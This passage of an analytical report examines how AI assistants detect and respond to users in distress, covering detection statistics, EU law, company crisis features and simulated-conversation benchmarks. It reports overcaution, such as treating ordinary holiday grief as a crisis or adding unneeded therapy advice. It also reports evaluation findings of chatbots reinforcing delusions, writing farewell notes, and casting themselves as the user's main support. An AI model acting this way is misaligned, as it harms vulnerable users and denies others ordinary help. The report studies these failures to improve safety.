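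That comparison is a little unfair, since the safe conversations in the test came from people's accounts of mental health problems, and chats about recipes would set off fewer false alarms. But the test had only 136 safe conversations. Showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 safe users takes about 3,000 safe conversations with no false alarms.

### What the date adds

A likelihood ratio expresses how strong a signal is. It is the share of true cases that show the signal divided by the share of other people who show it, so a ratio of 1 means that the signal is useless. To update an estimate, multiply the odds by the ratio:

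odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds of acute risk start at 1 to 666. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, giving odds of 90 to 666, or a probability of about 12%. New Year's Day alone multiplies the starting odds by about 1.33, to about 1 to 500, raising a given user's chance of being at acute risk from 0.15% to 0.20%.

Rough ratios for real signals show a similar gap between what people write and when they write it:

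| Signal | Approximate likelihood ratio | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from Areias and colleagues' detector on a single message | 15 to 44 | Messages that people labelled as self-harm risk |
| A death in the past 30 days | 2 | Self-harm or suicide in Danish records |
| Word use across a ChatGPT history (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1.5 | Depressive symptoms |
| A conversation between 23:00 and 04:59 (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1.5 | Depressive symptoms |
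| New Year's Day | 1.3 | Suicide deaths |

These ratios concern different outcomes, so they are only a guide. Multiplying the last three, as though they were independent and all applied to acute risk, gives about 2.9, which would raise a user's risk from 0.15% to 0.44%. If an assistant assumed that everyone with a matching history who wrote late on New Year's Day was suicidal, it would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

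The same small ratio is useful for planning. Suppose human reviewers spend an hour on each true case and five minutes on each false alarm. They need about 2,180 hours on the ordinary day in the example and about 2,630 on New Year's Day. The number of alarms rises by 4%, but the work rises by a fifth because more of the alarms are real. A manager can schedule extra staff for that date without knowing anything about any particular user.

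### Arguments for and against looking

Supporters of detection point out that people in trouble often don't say so. Someone who turns to AI to avoid burdening anyone, as most of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants did, may play down their distress with an assistant too. A single message can also look ordinary. A user who asks how to find a new home for a dog may be moving to a smaller flat. The question is more worrying if the same user has spent three weeks describing sleepless nights and feeling useless, and an assistant that ignores that history will miss a possible warning sign.

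How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the assistant does after one. At a positive predictive value of 12%, it wrongly flags about seven people for every one it flags correctly. That may be acceptable if the assistant only asks each of them a kind question, but it would be terrible if the assistant called the police or locked their accounts.

Detecting that a user is at risk also helps little if the assistant then responds badly. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested eight models on posts about suicide and self-harm. Telling a model that a post was suicidal made it more willing to engage but did not reliably make its reply safer. A response protocol written with clinicians made replies reliably safer and reduced refusals. A provider could include such a protocol in the assistant's standing instructions, for use whenever a user mentions suicide, without scoring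 every user in the background.

The main objection to inferring vulnerability is that it profiles people without their knowledge, so they can't correct a wrong label. They may still notice the label's effects. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a subtle change in an assistant's manner after someone discloses suicidal thoughts may come across as stigma and discourage them from seeking help. If the assistant guessed wrong, the change could be even harder to understand, because the user would have disclosed nothing to prompt it.

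Relying on the date can lead an assistant to guess wrong about a user, especially about their religion and family. An assistant that asks whether a user is lonely this Christmas assumes that they celebrate it. A gentle message on Mother's Day may be painful for someone who has lost a child and baffling to someone who cut off contact with their mother years ago and feels fine about it.

Surveillance could also make people less honest. Some people confide in AI because they are afraid to tell a professional. If they thought an assistant was assessing them too, some would stop confiding in it, and the provider would trade its best evidence for weaker evidence. In the example above, if one in 20 of the 1,350 people the detector finds began to hide their thoughts, it would miss about 68 of them. None of the detection tests measured this effect, so its size is unknown.

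### Respond, ask and remember with consent

A middle position avoids most of these problems. The assistant responds to what the user says, asks when it is unsure, and saves personal facts only if the user agrees.

If a man writes that his wife died last week and asks how to cancel her phone contract, the assistant can offer condolences and explain what the phone company will need. It has no reason to treat him as suicidal. In the dog example, it can help with the search and ask what led to the decision. If the answer is bleak, it can ask directly about suicide. The 2025 clinical evaluation cites research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not give people the idea and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. K-Bench suggests that some models already explore risk well, while others would need to improve.

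Remembering is harder to get right, because recalling an anniversary can be kind or intrusive, depending on whether the user wanted the assistant to do it. Sehgal and colleagues suggest replacing silent screening with lighter options, such as an optional summary of recurring themes, or a pointer to help only when someone discloses much more than usual. That pointer requires a record of what is usual for the user, so under the middle position the user would have to opt in.

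This approach will still miss people who hide their distress by saying "I'm fine". Someone in acute crisis may also be unable to choose privacy settings carefully, so a provider should ask for consent at a calmer time and make it easy to withdraw. These drawbacks seem smaller than those of covert profiling, given how weak the background signals are. A detector with far fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations could change this assessment.

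### EU law on inferred health and emotions

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans companies from processing data about health, including mental health, or religious belief unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception covers a threat to someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, so it would not justify routinely screening every user.

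The EU's Court of Justice has applied this protection to inferences. In 2022 it ruled that the name of an official's partner was sensitive data because it could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it ruled that an order for medicine from an online pharmacy is health data even when it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer.

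On that reasoning, a label such as "probably depressed" is almost certainly health data, even if it is wrong, and one such as "celebrates Christmas" may reveal religious belief. "In debt" or "recently bereaved" would not usually fall under Article 9, but they are still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for storing them and must generally show them to a user who asks.

The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on its reform. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, by White, reports that they would keep the existing definition of personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they would also let companies train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest", and that the European Parliament should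 settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides must then negotiate, and the current rules apply until they agree on a new law. In any case, training a model is a different use of data from labelling a user as vulnerable during a conversation.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, analysing the content of written text does not count, but analysing how someone types does. The rules therefore cover an assistant that infers sadness from a user's trembling voice, but not one that infers it from what the user writes.

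| AI Act rule on emotion recognition | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The last date was originally 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, explains that amendments published in July postponed it. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists emotion recognition among the systems affected. The delay does not cover most transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

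Paul, Weiss also describes draft guidance for companies whose AI has many uses. These companies would have to either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or meet the duties for high-risk systems. If a company advertised that its voice assistant could hear when a user is lonely at Christmas, it would struggle to argue that emotion recognition was not one of the assistant's purposes.

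## Company rules and laws: how assistants adjust their behaviour

AI companies have changed what their assistants do when a user seems to be in trouble. By late 2026 an assistant might soften its tone, show a crisis line, pass the conversation to a more careful model or trigger an alert to a relative. These responses depend on what the user writes, how old they seem and how long the session has lasted. None of the company documents reviewed here describes a change for vulnerable users at Christmas, New Year or in a public emergency, and the main laws on chatbots don't require one.

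### Tone, crisis lines and routing

The mildest adjustment is to change what the assistant says. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its rules for ChatGPT to make clear that the model should respect users' relationships with other people and pay closer attention to indirect signs of self-harm. In one published example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, and asks what makes these conversations easier.

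According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere.

Claude can suggest a crisis line in two ways. The model is trained to respond with care and point people towards human help. Separately, a classifier scans conversations and can trigger a banner with local services. Anthropic's published suicide and self-harm protocol extends the banner to users who want to help someone else and to fiction centred on suicide. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. The company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it.

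Google made a different choice for its assistant Gemini. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a card that lets a user call, text or chat with a crisis line in one touch. Once the card appears, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. That suits someone who needs ten minutes to decide, but it also stays visible to a novelist wrongly flagged as being in crisis.

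A company can also change which model answers. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which the company said followed safety rules more consistently.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also kept track of some warning signs across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They could help when a request looks ordinary on its own but worrying alongside the previous week's messages. They would do little for a user who is struggling with debt or bereavement but shows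 no sign of danger.

ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that safety researchers proposed the idea after a study with an MIT lab, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and OpenAI acted only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Character.AI introduced a reminder that appears after an hour of chat, along with a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line.

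Microsoft sells developers a filter, Azure AI Content Safety, that grades text about self-harm by severity. The filter can block a dangerous passage, but it does not determine what Copilot should offer a struggling widow. No Microsoft document reviewed here sets out Copilot's thresholds for redirection or measures their effect.

### Teenagers, parents and trusted contacts

Age is the one personal trait that several companies now try to infer or check, and they respond to it differently. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18 or over and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Google lets minors use Gemini but trains it not to claim to be human or simulate intimacy with them.

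OpenAI also lets teenagers use ChatGPT. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), also from OpenAI, says that users the system estimates to be under 18 get a version with stronger protections. A wrong estimate could put an adult in that version or leave a 15-year-old in the adult one.

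Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of acute distress. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that OpenAI extended the alerts beyond self-harm to include disordered eating, but did not disclose how long they take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one. The non-profit, which reviews technology for families, warns that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

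Outside tests soon gave that warning some support. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts did not reach parents. Outsiders can show that the system misses cases, but only OpenAI has the records to estimate how often.

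Adults can choose their own contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
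4. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It contains no part of the chat.

This design fits the principle of asking for consent at a calmer time, and a human check removes some false alarms. It works only for people who set it up. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. The feature can also fail after a bereavement without anyone noticing. If a woman named her mother as her contact and her mother has died, an alert at Christmas will go to a phone that nobody answers. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking users to confirm their contact from time to time.

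Meeting the one-hour target also depends on staffing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. It is unclear whether the same people review Trusted Contact cases. If reviewers take Christmas Day off, an alert could be delayed until the 27th.

### What the published results measure

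OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update produced 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its own standards, depending on the topic. It did not publish the starting rate in everyday use. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies in difficult conversations falling short if the starting rate was 10%, and 14% if it was 40%.

Clinicians found that the new model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on cases chosen for their difficulty. This is a smaller gain, and it is measured against an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the scores depend partly on which clinician gave them.

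The May 2026 changes to ChatGPT combined new training with the safety summaries. In OpenAI's internal tests, they raised the rate of safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about the user. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

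In simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the late-2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's post about protecting users' wellbeing. The models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on the subject. However, refusal is only one kind of over-reaction, and a model that answers a harmless question but adds an unneeded paragraph about therapy would still pass.

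In a Common Sense Media (2026) review, testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds signalled a crisis. Claude showed them crisis resources and kept its safeguards in place when they pushed back or changed the subject.

All of these figures describe replies, not whether more users reached help or came to less harm. Google's announcement includes no results.

### Does any assistant adjust by date?

The closest thing to a calendar adjustment in these documents is a setting based on time of day. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens With Stronger AI Safeguards* (2026) describes Study Hours and parent-set Quiet Hours, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. A family could use Quiet Hours to protect sleep, but the setting would also shut out a teenager who is awake and frightened at two in the morning, so parents need to make sure their child knows whom to call.

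OpenAI reported that in about two million replies on the day of the 2024 US presidential election and the day after, ChatGPT told people who asked about results to check news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The measure was a response to facts that were changing by the hour, not to users' vulnerability. Because it required no guesses about how the person asking felt, it is a good model for floods and other emergencies.

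Neither BMJ Group nor Partnership on AI, in their holiday advice, tells providers what their assistants should do in December. BMJ Group addressed clinicians, and Partnership on AI advises lonely users to look for local events, online communities and professional help.

A company could change its assistant's instructions over a holiday without announcing it. Outsiders could look for such a change by sending the same test messages before, during and after Christmas.

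### What the laws require

Two American states regulate companion chatbots. California's SB 243 covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which may well include general assistants that remember their users. It exempts some bots, including those that only handle customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish its details. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

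Anthropic's published protocol closely matches these requirements. It includes a warning that Claude may not suit minors, as SB 243 requires, but does not mention the law.

New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. It requires a protocol with crisis referrals, and users of every age must be reminded that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

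China's draft measures on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, are more demanding. They would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. If a user explicitly talked of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. That would get help to some people quickly, but it would also deter those who confide in AI because they fear what happens when they tell a professional. A provider that withdraws a feature would also have to handle the withdrawal properly, for example by giving notice.

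The EU's AI Act, by contrast, contains a ban rather than a duty to help. Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if it materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pushed high-interest loans on people it knew to be destitute could break this rule. Bereavement is harder to bring under the ban. The European Commission's guidelines treat loneliness, which can affect anyone, as outside it, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques could still apply.

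| Law | Text described | Duty when a user mentions suicide | Timed reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published protocol, including a crisis referral | Every three hours for known minors |
| New York companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Protocol, including a crisis referral | At the start and every three hours |
| China's measures | Draft of December 2025 | Human takeover and a call to a guardian or emergency contact | After two hours of continuous use |
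| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since 2 February 2025 | None | None |

Courts may add to these duties. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding.

SB 243 could also help fill the gap in the December data. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must post the data online. An annual total cannot show a holiday spike, but operators have to count their referrals to produce it and could easily break the count down by day.

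Researchers would need to read daily counts with care, because they would count notifications rather than people. If a company made its detector more sensitive in November, its count would also be higher in December, even if users were no more distressed. Publishing each day's total conversations and the date of any change to the detector would solve much of this problem.

### Lessons from Facebook and a florist

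Other companies have already seen the harm that can follow when they design software around how they expect people to feel on a date. In December 2014, Facebook promoted its Year in Review feature by showing users a sample built from their own photographs. The web designer Eric Meyer saw a picture of his six-year-old daughter Rebecca, who had died that year, surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party. The software worked well for people who had had a good year, and Meyer stressed in a blog post, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, that nobody had meant to hurt him.

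The picture had probably drawn a lot of attention from Meyer's friends, and the feature treated attention as a sign of a happy memory. Meyer suggested not showing a picture until the user has agreed to look, and asking before offering a preview. Both suggestions apply to assistants. In December 2025, OpenAI offered some ChatGPT users a recap of their year. For someone who spent that year asking about a parent's chemotherapy, an unrequested summary could be just as painful.

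In 2019 the British florist Bloom & Wild let customers opt out of its Mother's Day emails, and nearly 18,000 did. Other retailers copied the idea. The florist did not need to know whether a customer was bereaved, estranged or struggling to conceive, because the same opt-out suited all of them.

An email offering to let people opt out of Mother's Day reminders also reminds them of Mother's Day. An assistant could avoid this with a permanent setting that turns off seasonal greetings and anniversary reminders. The safest default is not to mention such dates unless the user has asked it to.

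### One message, three policies

Suppose a user writes in mid-December, "first Christmas without Mum, what do I cook?" The user may be bereaved, mentions Christmas and asks a practical question. A provider could follow one of three policies.

Under a policy of **the same high standard every day**, the assistant gives everyone a careful, manageable answer. It suggests a main dish that can go in the oven early, gives timings and doesn't assume the user has ever roasted anything. This protects people who reveal nothing about themselves, and it is easy to test because the right answer doesn't change from day to day. But if applied rigidly, the policy would give a grieving daughter the same menu as a student cooking for friends, and ignoring her words "without Mum" would seem cold.

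**Adjustment to what the user says.** When a user mentions a loss while asking what to cook, the assistant responds to the loss first and then to the question. It might write, "I'm sorry. The first one can be hard. Would you like to make what she used to cook, or something different?" It could then ask how many people are coming, because the user may be eating alone and need a smaller recipe.

The wording matters because the message is ambiguous. Mum may have died, but she may also be in hospital, on a cruise or no longer speaking to the family. A short expression of sympathy suits most of these situations, while a paragraph on the stages of grief might help only if she has died. If the user replies that they can't see the point of Christmas or anything else, the assistant has a reason to ask directly about suicide and offer a crisis line.

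**Adjustment by calendar.** The cautious form of this policy makes the assistant quicker to treat sadness as a crisis during the holidays. It now answers the same message with a crisis number, a suggestion to see a therapist and a reminder that AI can't replace human connection, and it may leave out the recipe. The user learns that the assistant treats ordinary grief as an emergency. They may be less likely to mention their mother again, or to take the crisis number seriously if they need it later.

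The policy is also inconsistent. Someone who plans ahead and sends the message in October gets a recipe. The assistant is also less cautious with someone who writes in March that they can't go on than with someone who writes the same thing in December, although the danger may be the same.

The date, even New Year's Day, is very weak evidence about any one person. Supporters of adjusting tone by date could reply that the date is easy to check, requires no personal data and affects everyone equally. They could add that a slightly gentler tone in December would do no harm, but a gentler tone that helps then would presumably help in June too.

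The first two policies work well together because the everyday standard sets the minimum and the user's own words determine what to add. In its call for research on wellbeing, Anthropic gives a non-seasonal example: diet and exercise tips that are fine for most people could harm a user who has described a history of disordered eating. It asks researchers to test for both harm and excessive caution, the two errors that the Christmas message can produce.

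The date still helps an assistant give accurate information. If a cook discovers on Christmas morning that the turkey is frozen solid, an assistant that has the date will not send them to a closed supermarket.

### How many people can an assistant refer?

When an assistant redirects a user to a crisis line, someone there has to be able to answer. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. When ChatGPT had 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people. If 5% of them followed a redirection, crisis lines would receive 60,000 more contacts a week.

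For comparison, KFF's figure for 988 of around 700,000 contacts a month is about 160,000 a week. The extra contacts would equal more than a third of that. But ChatGPT's users live all over the world and 988 serves only the United States, so the comparison shows the scale and is not a forecast. The result also changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Extra contacts a week | Compared with 988's weekly volume |
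|---|---|---|
| 800 million users, 5% follow the redirection | 60,000 | 37% |
| One billion users, 5% follow | 75,000 | 46% |
| 800 million users, 1% follow | 12,000 | 7% |
| 800 million users, 5% follow, 15% of them in the US | 9,000 | 6% |

*Only the last row estimates contacts that would go to 988 itself. The 5%, 1% and 15% are illustrative.*

The second row is closer to ChatGPT's current size, since OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than one billion weekly users. The 5% is the least certain figure. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported contacting a helpline after turning to AI in a crisis, so the true rate may be lower. Some of those who do call would have called anyway, so they would not add to the total.

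More contacts from people at risk are good if someone answers. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes many helplines as underfunded, understaffed and overwhelmed. Google's charitable arm has promised crisis lines $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year. That would be about $3 for each of the 3.1 million yearly contacts in the basic example.

A calendar policy could greatly increase the load on crisis lines. Suppose a company lowered its threshold over Christmas week and showed a crisis line to 1% of its 800 million users instead of 0.15%. That would add 6.8 million people, most of them not in acute danger. If one in 100 of them made contact, crisis lines would receive another 68,000 contacts, more than the original 60,000, in a week when volunteers want to be with their families. People at immediate risk would have to wait behind people whom an assistant had referred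 because they sounded sad.

Providers can limit this by matching the referral to the need. A friend or a bereavement group may help someone who is grieving but safe more than a crisis line would. For someone in crisis, the assistant should suggest the crisis line first. Companies could also tell crisis lines before they change a detector, and share how many referrals they expect so that managers can plan their rotas.

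### Local numbers, holiday hours and product changes

A crisis number is useful only if it works where the user is. Claude's banner selects services by location from a directory run by the company ThroughLine, which covers more than 170 countries. Location alone may not identify the right service at Christmas, when many people travel. A woman from Leeds who is staying with relatives in Spain may need a Spanish emergency number but prefer to talk to someone in English. The assistant can ask which country she is in and offer both the local emergency number and an English-speaking service.

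According to Anthropic's help page, most, but not all, crisis lines operate around the clock. Text services can be much slower than calls on a busy night. The page's advice for anyone who has to wait is to stay on the line, try another method, contact a different service, or work through a safety plan in the meantime. An assistant could include that advice with every referral, since a user who has to wait may not come back to ask for it.

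Assistants should take the same care with practical services. "Ring your doctor tomorrow" is poor advice on Christmas Day in England, because 26 December is also a public holiday. Someone who has run out of medicine needs an open pharmacy or the urgent care number. Correct holiday hours may help people dealing with flooding, debt or recent homelessness more than any change in tone.

Finally, a provider chooses when to withdraw a model or a popular feature. Nobody has shown that retiring GPT-4o just before Valentine's Day made users' distress worse, but a company can easily avoid such dates. It could hold off on optional withdrawals from mid-December to the second week of January, when friends may be away and support staff are scarce, and announce later changes well in advance.

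A company with users worldwide can't schedule around every festival, because a quiet week in London may be Lunar New Year in Seoul. It could avoid the largest holidays in its main markets and give long notice elsewhere. But if a model is putting people in danger, the company should withdraw it at once, even during a major holiday.

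## Simulated conversations: testing assistants under vulnerable conditions

In tests where a language model or a fixed script plays the user, the newest assistants do well when the user states a crisis plainly. They do less well when the user refuses help or hides the danger in a practical request, and some get worse as the conversation goes on. No test reviewed here is reported to check whether an assistant behaves differently at 3 a.m., on New Year's Day or on the anniversary of a death, although such a test would be fairly easy to run.

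### One answer, two users

Suppose a user who is two months behind on rent asks which debt to pay off first, without mentioning the rent. The assistant gives the standard advice, which is to start with the debt that has the highest interest rate. The user could lose their home by following it, but a rater who sees only the question and the answer would probably call it safe.

Kempermann and colleagues measured how much knowing the user's circumstances changes a safety score. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. OpenAI's o3 model rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It judged each answer both for a generic user (context-blind rating) and for a particular person, using one of 72 profiles that professionals had written (context-aware rating).

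| User's vulnerability | Context-blind score | Context-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 4 for health, about the same as context-blind for money |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

Users might close this gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances, so the team added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With more facts, the context-aware score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind score. The choice of facts did not explain the remaining gap. On average, the five facts that users said they would be most likely to mention included 4.5 of the five that professionals thought most relevant on health topics, and 3.75 on money topics.

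The team did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The two-point drop could be partly an artefact, because o3 may rate any answer lower after reading about someone's illness, debts and isolation. Researchers could test this by giving o3 profiles whose hardships have no bearing on the question. If scores still fell, the cause would be the hardship rather than the advice.

*Personalized Safety in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Wu, Sun and colleagues, introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark that gives the user's context to the assistant instead of the judge. Its 14,000 scenarios cover seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job, health and emotional state. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered with and without these facts. Having the facts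 raised their average rating by 43.2%, from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

That average combines sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the reply fits the user's situation. The last measure directly rewards tailoring, so a reply could score higher by mentioning the user's job without being any safer. Real users also rarely give so much detail. Only about 0.4% of the Reddit posts the team examined revealed at least seven of the ten facts.

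An assistant can ask the user for missing information. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which facts to request and decides when it has enough to answer. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. In the debt example, one question about missed rent would be enough.

### What assistants do after the first reply

Most tests of longer conversations work like VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). One chatbot plays a user with a set persona, a judge scores the conversation, and the scores are combined into a rating for the assistant. Most of the VERA-MH team work for Spring Health, a mental health company. The test's first version covers only suicide risk, and according to Vowels and colleagues it has been applied to 90 conversations with models from three providers.

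In their October 2026 study, Nepal and colleagues ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots. After disclosing suicidal thoughts, the user turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. All the chatbots recommended help at the start, but the average number of refusals they persisted through ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

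An assistant can stop recommending help and still attend to the danger. The four Claude models rarely repeated the suggestion to seek help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed.

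The chatbots rarely asked why a user had refused outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged it, 2.0% asked what was preventing the user from getting it. On a public holiday the obstacle may be practical, such as a closed doctor's surgery or a house full of relatives, and an assistant that asked could suggest a text service or an open clinic. Chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner also tended to present themselves more often as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80).

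Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many times an assistant should repeat itself, so a higher number isn't necessarily better. Their simulated user had no age, history or circumstances and always refused in the same scripted words. The team tested the models through the developer interface, which lacks consumer app features such as Claude's crisis banner.

K-Bench simulates 200 patients in more depth, giving each a history and letting the conversation run for up to 20 turns so that risk can emerge gradually. In the September 2026 results, overall scores ranged from 81.2 to 99.0 out of 100, with GPT-5.5 highest. Scores for handling risk varied far more, from 52.4 to 96.1, with Claude Fable 5 highest. A model with a high overall score can therefore still be mediocre at handling risk, which matters most in a crisis.

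K-Bench also suggests that a company planning to give its assistant gentler instructions over Christmas would need to test them on the exact model it plans to use. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model was instructed to behave therapeutically. The instructions raised the risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. The average change was close to zero, but one weak model gained 17.9 points and another model lost 6.1. Longer reasoning did not help on average either; results improved in nine of 30 pairs and worsened in 21.

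The largest of these evaluations comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models. The users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

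Most of the remaining failures occurred when the model treated the user's situation as a task. Some models still helped with a farewell note, or with a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway, and that reply would pass a test that only checked for a crisis number.

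Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the developer interface and found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This reduces the concern about other tests that used developer interfaces.

How often chatbots refer simulated users to help depends heavily on what those users say. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in almost every first reply, perhaps because their simulated user always began by explicitly stating a wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide. *DistressBench* (2026) uses simulated conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, but its scoring of referrals assumes American services, so a high score would not show that an assistant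 gives users in other countries the right number.

### Long conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which tested nine chatbots with 30 kinds of simulated user in conversations of up to ten turns. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that concerning behaviour across the 810 conversations often built up over several replies, as validation and reassurance reinforced the user's underlying problem. An early intervention reduced such behaviour for the next five turns.

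*DelusionEval* (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. It had current models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Longer histories substantially increased the rate of harmful replies, and newer or larger models were not consistently better.

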